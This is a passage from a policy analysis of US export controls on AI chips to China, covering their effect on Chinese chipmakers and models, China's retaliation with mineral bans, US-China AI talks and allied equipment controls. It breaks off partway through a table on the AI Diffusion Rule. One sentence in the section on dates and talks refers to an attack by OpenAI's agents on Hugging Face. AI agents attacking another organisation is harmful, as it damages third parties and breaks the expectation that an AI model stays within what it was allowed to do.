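Controls on finished chips limit Chinese developers immediately, and lifting them would help those developers almost as quickly. The January 2026 rule could have let China buy nearly one million H200s, which would have outweighed Huawei's likely output that year. Controls on chipmaking equipment take years to have much effect, because factories keep the machines they already have. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations already blames them for keeping SMIC at 7-nanometre technology.

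Past output is an unreliable guide to how much the equipment controls limit Chinese chipmaking, because many "Chinese" chips contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of Huawei's growth in 2025 therefore came from gaps in the foundry and memory controls rather than from better Chinese factories.

The rule of November 2026 tries to close one such gap. Foundries and packaging companies could previously clear advanced chips for Chinese designers through their own certification, without a licence. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that they now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Only companies based in Taiwan or a group of partner countries can be authorised, which also excludes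 designers in Israel. ChinaTalk reports that this closes the loophole. The provision is too new to show an effect in shipments, and it does not cover chips that SMIC makes with machines it already owns. Its main effect should be to make Chinese designers more dependent on SMIC.

### Whether the controls speeded up self-sufficiency

Sales figures give some support to Huang's argument that the controls hand customers to Huawei. 莊 calls the result a forced demand for substitutes. According to Bernstein, sales of Chinese AI chips are growing at 74 per cent a year and will cover 39 per cent of Chinese demand in 2026 and exceed it in 2028.

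Huang also expects Chinese developers to improve Huawei's software, CANN, if they cannot use Nvidia's. Developers improve software by pushing it to its limits and reporting what breaks, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies may share more about their models with Huawei than secretive Western developers would share with a supplier. It says this process of improvement has barely begun, and Chinese developers still take Nvidia chips when they can get them.

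The dates support Feith's reply that China's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that China was working on its own chips for years before the AI boom. The Institute for Progress says China will probably create demand for domestic chips by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, whatever the United States sells. Reuters, citing two sources, reported that Chinese regulators have since told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

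But the history only partly supports the defenders' case. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, Huawei became the centre of the state's chip programme after the United States sanctioned the company in 2019, so an earlier American restriction helped shape the current programme.

It is easier to judge whether the controls left China better off, at least for 2026, than how much they sped up its chip programme. If the controls were responsible for every AI chip that China makes, they would have added about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. That estimate takes Huawei's 880,000 and adds the other makers in the same proportion as in ChinaTalk's count. China would still have lost computing power if free trade would have brought it more than that. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba sought for Southeast Asia would alone have roughly matched the total.

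The longer run is less certain. Bernstein forecasts that China will meet its own demand by 2028, while Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei may make only 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Both could be right, because Bernstein compares what Chinese companies sell with what Chinese buyers want, while Epoch AI compares computing power, counts only Huawei, and assumes no foreign memory. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, which is a guess, it gives less than a third as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China could therefore spend a great deal and satisfy its own buyers but still have far less computing power than the United States.

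Replacing American chips also slows Chinese developers down. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that scarce computing power forces them to choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against later sanctions. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

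### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI has also estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this comparison doesn't separate models by country. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

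How much the controls appear to limit Chinese developers depends on the test. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that it performed significantly below the latest American models in a joint American and British government assessment of cyber abilities. The government assessment deserves more weight because developers pick the benchmarks they publish, but it covers only one kind of ability.

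None of these lags measures the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's figures begin in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier gap to compare them with. If China trails by seven months, then without the controls it might have been level, ahead, or still seven months behind.

A strong Chinese model in early 2025 was poor evidence about the controls in force from October 2023, because Chinese companies had legally bought about 116,000 H800s before then. Yet DeepSeek's R1 helped convince many commentators that the controls were useless. In February 2025 it came within five points of the best American models on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but on Epoch AI's index they didn't. His larger point was that comparing the best models misses the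 American advantage in total computing power.

### What developers report and which chips they used

Chinese developers complain of shortages of computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years, Hindustan Times reports. DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai) have named computing power as their main obstacle, according to 莊. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese industry figures as lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

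These statements are some evidence of a chip shortage, since a company has little to gain from telling investors that its next model will be late. But a shortage is also a useful excuse for a weak model, and American companies complain of shortages too, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply everywhere.

Sources disagree about which chips the recent models ran on. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled them. Critics have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand and of copying American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek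 Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside an unverified leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently compares Huawei's systems with Nvidia's.

If DePue is right, the recent models show how much Chinese developers still need American chips. The models would then be evidence that the controls leaked, and a poor guide to how China would do if no restricted chips got through.

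### The missing comparison

Besides chips, Chinese developers have talented researchers, ways to train with fewer operations, and other companies' models to learn from, all of which help them keep up. Anthropic attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes in the controls and "large-scale distillation attacks", and concludes that the controls have been "incredibly successful". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and its explanation would also fit nearly any result, because a long lag could be credited to the controls and a short one blamed on copying.

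IFP tried to estimate the effect of distillation. It calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead was 6.5 months. Heffernan reports that IFP attributes the difference to distillation. Better methods, or rented chips that IFP did not count, could also explain some of it.

The calculation also depends on how fast the frontier advances. If a year of American progress is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in compute, a 16-fold gap equals 13 months. If a year were equivalent to only a fivefold increase, the same gap would equal 21 months.

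Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, so the controls caused only part of the 16-fold gap. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese counterparts to invest $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to one.

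Suppose that without controls the gap in training compute would match the 7.5-fold gap in spending. At IFP's rate, that would produce a lead of a little over nine months, while the actual 16-fold gap produces one of 13 months. The controls would then account for three or four months of the lead, before accounting for any copying. This estimate is rough, because not all the spending goes on chips and the Chinese companies might invest far more if they could buy what they wanted and earn money from it. If they did, the controls would account for more of the lead.

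Companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea are a crude comparison group, since they could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout. None of them has produced a model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 either. Unrestricted access to chips is evidently not enough to reach the frontier, and part of China's lag probably has the same causes as theirs, such as less capital and a later start. But China has more AI researchers and larger technology companies than any of those countries, so it might have made better use of that access.

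The November 2026 rule will provide a somewhat better test. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai depend more on rented chips, and they have to keep releasing models to raise money. If computing power matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, the smaller companies should fall behind the larger ones in 2027. But the smaller companies also have less money, and American developers have begun to block distillation at the same time. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the rule or the blocking of distillation was responsible.

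### Training and serving

The controls may limit the use of Chinese models more than their creation. A frontier training run of the size calculated earlier takes 146,000 H100s for 100 days, which is about 3 per cent of IFP's figure for Chinese computing power. No Chinese company controls all of that computing power, and much of it consists of weak or scattered chips, but ByteDance or Alibaba could plausibly gather enough for one run. Developing a frontier model also takes many smaller experiments, and a successful model then needs chips for as long as people use it. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, serving users takes more chips than training. Even OpenAI, which spends heavily on research, used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve users.

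A shortage of chips for running models hurts a company in ways that benchmarks don't measure. The company has to limit its users or charge more, so it earns less to spend on the next model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, though prices in China are also lower. The shortage also steers developers towards models that need less computing power. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan said that China concentrates on efficiency, wide adoption and robots partly because it lacks computing power and capital, and partly because its government prefers those aims.

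Serving is also where Chinese chips come closest to being good enough. Shipments of AI processors other than GPUs, many of which serve finished models, rose by nearly 80 per cent in the first half of 2026, while shipments of GPUs fell by 26 per cent. The controls will therefore probably stop limiting serving before they stop limiting frontier training.

Limits on serving matter in a race because they reduce what Chinese companies earn and how many people and government offices use their models. They do less to restrain dangerous AI, because a dangerous model has to be trained only once. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone outside China can now run it on American chips they can get without breaking export rules.

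## China's retaliation and the effect on talks about AI

China retaliated against the controls, which may have added a few months to the American lead. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and since December 2024 it has restricted their export, much as the United States restricts chips. The two countries discussed AI more often in 2026 than in any earlier year, although critics of the controls think a government that is refused chips will not agree to limit dangerous AI.

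### Answers to chip rules and answers to tariffs

| Date | What China did | What it was answering |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Chip rules: the package of 2 December on memory and chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Widened the rare-earth controls | The affiliates rule, an export control that covered more than chips |
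| November 2025 | Suspended the October controls and the general minerals ban | The truce that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan |
| August 2026 | Restricted drone exports, penalised six US organisations and took other steps | Curbs on Chinese telecoms, drones, robots and other goods; sanctions over Xinjiang |
| 17 November 2026 | Threatened countermeasures | Chip rules: the data-centre rule |
| 24 November 2026 | Extended the pause on the minerals ban by two months | No new American act; the pause was about to run out |

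China's Ministry of Commerce announced the minerals ban the day after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory. According to Global Times, the first of the notice's two clauses bars exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally prohibits exports of the listed minerals to anyone in the United States and requires stricter checks on who will use Chinese graphite and for what. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

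It is less clear what provoked China's April 2025 licensing system for rare earths. These metals are used in strong magnets, among other things, and every American missile guidance system contains such magnets. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, links the licences to the worldwide tariffs that Trump had just announced. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, traces them to American technology controls. He writes that China had been preparing such a system since 2022 and that the controls forced it to get serious.

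Both explanations can be true. China may have built its licensing system for minerals because of the chip controls, then used it because of the tariffs. If so, repealing the chip controls now would not remove the danger, because China could still use the system in the next tariff dispute.

According to CNA, China's October 2025 controls were a response to the US affiliates rule, which had extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. By then China was also copying American methods. Triolo calls its new system a mirror image of the American one, with controls on end uses and rules that apply outside China's borders.

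Under the Busan truce, each government suspended its latest measures for a year. China's minerals had thus helped it win a pause in an American export control, though the chip thresholds stayed in force.

China's countermeasures of August 2026 were unrelated to chips. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson cited American restrictions on telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers, submarine cables, robotics equipment and power inverters. China began reviewing every export of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and suspended some factory inspections by American certification agencies. It also barred six US organisations from dealings in China because they had supported American sanctions over Xinjiang. The spokesperson called the measures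 "overall restrained".

China's only direct responses to chip rules were the minerals ban and the threat of November 2026. The United States would probably have faced the rare-earth licences of April 2025 because of its tariffs alone, so critics who blame the chip controls for all the harm from China's retaliation overstate their case. But the minerals ban and the risk that China will bring it back are real harms of the chip controls.

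### Why China threatened retaliation and then waited

On 17 November, the day after BIS issued the data-centre rule, the Chinese commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It promised countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. A week later, the ministry extended the pause on the minerals ban until 27 January 2027.

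Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, was more cautious. She told VOA that China had only prolonged a suspension, by two months, and had kept its general licensing requirements.

China had good reasons to wait. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that new rare-earth controls would end the trade truce. China also did not yet know how strictly the United States would enforce the data-centre rule. The truce expires on 10 January, the pause on the minerals ban now ends 17 days later, and the deadline for data-centre operators to obtain licences falls three weeks after that. China can therefore decide whether to resume the minerals ban after it knows whether the truce has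 survived, and before the rule has most of its effects on Chinese companies.

If China does retaliate in January, it may be hard to tell which US measure it is responding to. The day after China extended the pause, the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity, and China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. Chinese officials could present one set of mineral controls as a response to the tariff, the chip rule or both.

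China has never suspended the first clause of the 2024 notice, which bans supplying American military users. The United States likewise excluded military users from the H200 sales when it relaxed other limits. Both governments have instead bargained over what the other's civilian companies may buy. The military bans therefore most resemble security limits, while the civilian controls most resemble instruments of competition.

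### Chip measures and AI talks since 2024

If the controls undermined cooperation in a simple way, talks about AI would stop after a new restriction and resume when the United States relaxed one.

| Talks | What came of them | American chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views between officials | BIS had revised its 2023 rules a month earlier |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory a few weeks later |
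| Beijing, May 2026 | An agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | BIS had allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales since January |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A first session of the dialogue; an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents | BIS issued its next major rule about seven weeks later |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Statements about human control, which the two sides describe differently | BIS had issued the data-centre rule three days earlier |

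In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry but still discussed AI risks. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as the Czech Centrum.cz report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. There is no sign that China withdrew from that understanding when BIS restricted memory chip exports, although it immediately retaliated with trade measures.

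Official talks on AI then lapsed. When the two governments planned a session for September 2026, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The lapse in talks did not closely track changes in the controls. During the lapse, the United States banned the H20, allowed it again and then approved the H200, and no AI talks followed the first two changes.

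Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it the following week, according to South China Morning Post (2026). The United States had relaxed its policy on the H200 four months earlier, which would fit the view that fewer restrictions make talks easier. But alarm about new models that spring could have brought the two sides together whatever the United States was doing about chips. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview about the talks, spoke of a "step function" in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model and expected similar gains from Google and OpenAI.

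The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI on 20 September in New York. China's commerce ministry said it took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who discussed the dangers of AI were therefore also responsible for tariffs. That makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, and a trade dispute could interrupt the work on AI.

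After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments published almost the same sentences about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither sets a limit on any model. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would have to tell each other.

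Trump did not want much more than this. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In Washington, Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, which suggests a somewhat larger role for governments. According to China's account, he also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

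### What each side reported from Shenzhen

The data-centre rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the meeting, covers AI only briefly. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep the technology under human control. It does not mention chips or the military use of AI.

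Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China shares this understanding, the agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

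The two accounts are compatible, since keeping AI under human control could include keeping it from launching attacks. But China has not publicly confirmed the military part. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and neither government has answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. For now, each army can decide for itself how far the understanding limits its use of AI.

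It is also unclear whether another session of the dialogue took place. The September agreement promised another exchange in November. On 10 November Bessent said that a dialogue in Shenzhen would share methods of testing models and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's later remarks mentions such a session. Sharing test methods would be the most useful step so far for safety, because it could help developers in both countries find dangerous abilities before they release a model.

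China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chips. Xi said that the two sides should manage the disagreements they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation, which the Bloomberg report in NDTV describes as a veiled reference to the new American measures. He may have avoided naming chips to keep them from spoiling the meeting, because officials were handling them elsewhere, or because he had raised them in private. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both condemned the rule two days before, so his silence does not show that China had stopped caring about it.

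Trump gave conflicting messages about AI regulation that week. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reports, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### China's proposal for a world AI organisation

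China is also building institutions that do not depend on American agreement. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in the city. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he listed the shortage of chips among the obstacles to its development.

Chinese officials had used similar language before. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that hinder other countries' work on AI. It also opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. Neither text had to name the United States for the description to fit the American chip controls closely. The description would also fit a supplier club, a group of exporters that agree to withhold chips on common terms.

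At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that cannot buy enough American chips, or fears losing access to them, has a reason to listen when China promises cooperation open to all. The controls therefore give China's diplomats a good argument, regardless of how they affect Chinese AI developers.

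The proposal would let other countries join on more equal terms than the American controls do, but it would do less to restrain AI development, at least as Chinese officials have presented it, because they emphasise wider access to AI and shared development. An organisation could give every member more computing power without limiting what any of them trains. The United States is unlikely to join a body that grew out of criticism of its export rules, particularly while its president rejects global regulation.

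China would probably have sought influence over AI rules even without US chip controls, since most large powers want a say in international standards. The controls help explain how China worded its proposals more than why it made them.

### Whether the controls block a deeper agreement

The claim that export controls hinder agreement is strongest for commitments that would require China to give something up. A hotline would require it to give up almost nothing, so China can agree to one while protesting the chip controls. If China agreed to limit the largest training runs, it would do so while it had far less computing power than the United States, and it could suspect that the limit would make the American lead permanent.

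An agreement to limit AI training would also require each side to count the other's chips. Chinese companies that hold smuggled chips would have to reveal them to the US government, which banned the sales, and an accurate count would show American officials which gaps in the controls to close. The controls therefore give China a reason to hide the information that such an agreement would need. This argument rests on incentives, and no account of the talks describes China rejecting a proposed limit on training because of chips.

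Some of the evidence that the export controls have hurt talks about AI is weaker than it looks. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen, but she blamed the Nvidia scandal and the open quarrel in Trump's cabinet. Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to", she said. Better coordination in Washington could solve that problem without changing the controls.

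### Whether the controls are beside the point

The best evidence that export controls and the AI talks are separate comes from Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that, after the September talks in New York, Greer said export controls had not been on the agenda when the negotiators discussed AI. If he is right, China did not demand chips as a condition for discussing AI risks. Bessent made a similar point about Shenzhen when he said that keeping a human involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

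Rivals have also made agreements while technology restrictions were in place. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and limited nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western governments maintained an embargo on advanced technology through CoCom. The comparison supports small AI agreements better than large ones, because the chip controls affect how much AI China can develop, which a serious agreement would have to cover, whereas the embargo did not determine how many missiles the Soviet Union could build.

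Some obstacles to a deeper agreement have little to do with chips. Trump has resisted global rules, and China's foreign ministry rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace. Lifting the controls would not produce a binding limit if neither government wants one.

Greer's remark is limited evidence because he had a political reason to show that he had not put chips up for negotiation, and he spoke only about the part of the meeting about AI. The same officials could have discussed export controls later as a trade matter. He also spoke eight weeks before the data-centre rule, which China said had broken the presidents' understanding.

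### Whether the controls give China a reason to talk

Garcia Herrero thinks the controls push China to work with Trump. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," she said in the Bloomberg report, and she advised Xi's team to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's administration. On this view, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader, partly because he feared further chip rules. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, expects pressure for stricter controls to grow in January, when Democrats take over Congress. That gives China more reason to reach an agreement with Trump before then.

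In May Bessent doubted that there would be any AI talks if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", The Daily Signal reports. Chinese commentators, by contrast, say the Trump administration asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Neither claim is worth much without evidence from inside the governments.

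Fear of more controls gives China a reason to talk to Trump, but mostly about tariffs and chips. This does not mean China will accept limits on AI. Persuading it to do so would probably require offering chips in return for safeguards, and the negotiators apparently made no such offer in September.

Bessent's position could make such a bargain easier. He leads the dialogue with China on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and his department helped write the data-centre rule, so Chinese negotiators are dealing with someone who has influence over both subjects. But they may wonder whether he wants to reduce a shared danger or preserve the American lead, which after Shenzhen he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

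### Why the dates cannot settle it

The order of events does not favour any one of these explanations. The United States changed its chip rules, or announced a change, about a dozen times between April 2024 and November 2026, roughly once a quarter, so many meetings would have fallen within weeks of a chip measure even if the two had no connection. BIS widened its controls the day before Xi announced his AI initiative in October 2023, but a speech at a large international forum takes longer than a day to prepare. China extended its minerals pause hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang regain his post at Nvidia, but the pause was due to lapse that week.

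A separate event can also lead to both chip restrictions and talks. An incident like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gives officials a reason both to keep powerful chips from a rival and to set up a hotline with it. Diplomacy can also affect restrictions, as when Trump put off tougher chip limits because he was about to visit China.

The dates also don't show agreements that never happened. The table would look the same whether the controls had blocked a treaty in 2025 or nobody had wanted one. Five rounds of talks are too few for statistical analysis, and they took place under different presidents, on different subjects and at different stages of the technology.

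Negotiators' accounts are better evidence because they can show what each side asked for, but so far they come mainly from American officials speaking to reporters. Based on these accounts, the controls probably do not block all cooperation, since China continued talks on AI risks in Shenzhen three days after a major new restriction. It is unclear whether the controls would block an agreement that required substantial concessions, because neither government is known to have proposed one.

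A proposal to limit training would be a much better test of whether the export controls stand in the way of an agreement. If Chinese negotiators asked for chips in return, the controls would be an obstacle that the United States could choose to remove. If they refused even when offered chips, something else would be the cause. China's decision on the minerals in January could provide a smaller test. If China retaliated again and the dialogue continued, that would show that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from their trade dispute.

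## Allies and third countries

The United States cannot enforce the chip controls alone. Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines that China needs to manufacture chips, and companies in Southeast Asia own data centres that Chinese developers rent. The governments of those countries have mostly accepted American rules, either because they agree with them or because they have little choice. A government that agrees with a rule will probably keep enforcing it when doing so becomes costly, but one that gave way to pressure has a reason to stop as soon as it can buy chips or sell machines elsewhere.

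### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still serve Chinese factories that their American competitors had to turn away. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes an American official who admitted that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The United States reportedly reached a deal with the Dutch and Japanese governments in early 2023. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this".

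| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| In force | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Legal basis | Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets member states add controls for public security | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 |
| Equipment | ASML's more advanced immersion machines (the NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools | 23 types, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection |

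Immersion machines shine deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water, which lets them print finer lines than "dry" machines. Until September 2024, the Dutch government left the licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to the United States. Dutch controls did not cover dry machines.

In Senate testimony that CSIS quotes, former US export control official Kevin Wolf described what the deal left out. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, while Americans needed a licence. Dutch law therefore let a Dutch engineer keep servicing machines in a factory that an American engineer had to leave. Neither government adopted anything like the US Entity List or restricted supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. Japan also did not adopt a policy of refusing licences by default.

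Chinese factories stocked up on chipmaking equipment in the months before the rules took effect. In June and July 2023 they imported $5 billion of it, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

Both governments restricted certain goods but let their companies keep other business in China. These narrower terms suggest that they had some freedom to choose, since they would probably have copied more of the American rule if they had simply given in. But they acted only after the United States had asked them to, so the decision was not entirely their own.

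### Missing powers and missing will

CSIS compared the legal powers of several allies as they stood in early 2025 and found that weak laws and reluctant governments both partly explain the gaps in allied export controls.

| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can apply to one country and to goods made abroad | Can add goods to their own lists, but have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
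| Named buyers | Entity List | EU states have to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Forbidden uses | Include making advanced chips in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Help from citizens | Restricted for advanced chipmaking in China | Restricted only for weapons of mass destruction |

Allied governments can use their powers over listed goods to restrict chips and chipmaking machines. Japan used a law more than 70 years old, so a lack of legal authority cannot explain why its controls started nine months after the American ones. CSIS leaves open whether the delay was caused by poor American diplomacy or by a lack of will in the Japanese and Dutch governments.

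EU governments lack a power to restrict named buyers through export law and would need new legislation to copy the Entity List. Allied governments' lack of power over their citizens' services to chipmakers is partly a matter of interpretation. BIS extended an older power over weapons work to chipmaking by finding that advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments have similar powers over weapons work but do not accept that reading.

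South Korea and Taiwan have found other ways to restrict help to Chinese chipmakers. South Korea has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from taking technology to China when it thought the transfer would hurt Korean competitiveness, even without a military reason. Governments seem to find legal authority for a restriction more easily when it also protects their own industry.

A control that a government wants can still fail if the government lacks the powers to make it work. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese suppliers moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licence rule did not apply.

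The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for joint controls, cannot easily fill these gaps. Its members, which include Russia, must agree unanimously on each new item, and adding one can take up to three years. Its founding document also says that members will not direct the arrangement against any state, so a rule aimed at China would break that principle even if Russia allowed it.

### American pressure on allies

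The United States has also tried to bypass allied reluctance. It claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). According to CSIS, foreign machines fall under the expanded rule if they contain any American-origin chips, and BIS defines these so broadly that nearly every chip in the world qualifies. The rule covered South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory, but South Korea could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Japan and the Netherlands were already exempt.

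If South Korea adopted export controls like those of the United States, it would be consenting in a limited sense, because its companies would face restrictions whatever it decided. It would be choosing only whether Seoul or Washington issued the licences.

Some US senators want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) lists this among several proposals before the Senate in mid-November. Congress cannot legislate for other countries, so such a law would have to rely on penalties or on American jurisdiction over the chipmaking machines. It could close the servicing gap sooner than diplomacy would, but allied governments would have less reason to regard the controls as their own.

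### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to fit the whole world into one licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* summarises the aim of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

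| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
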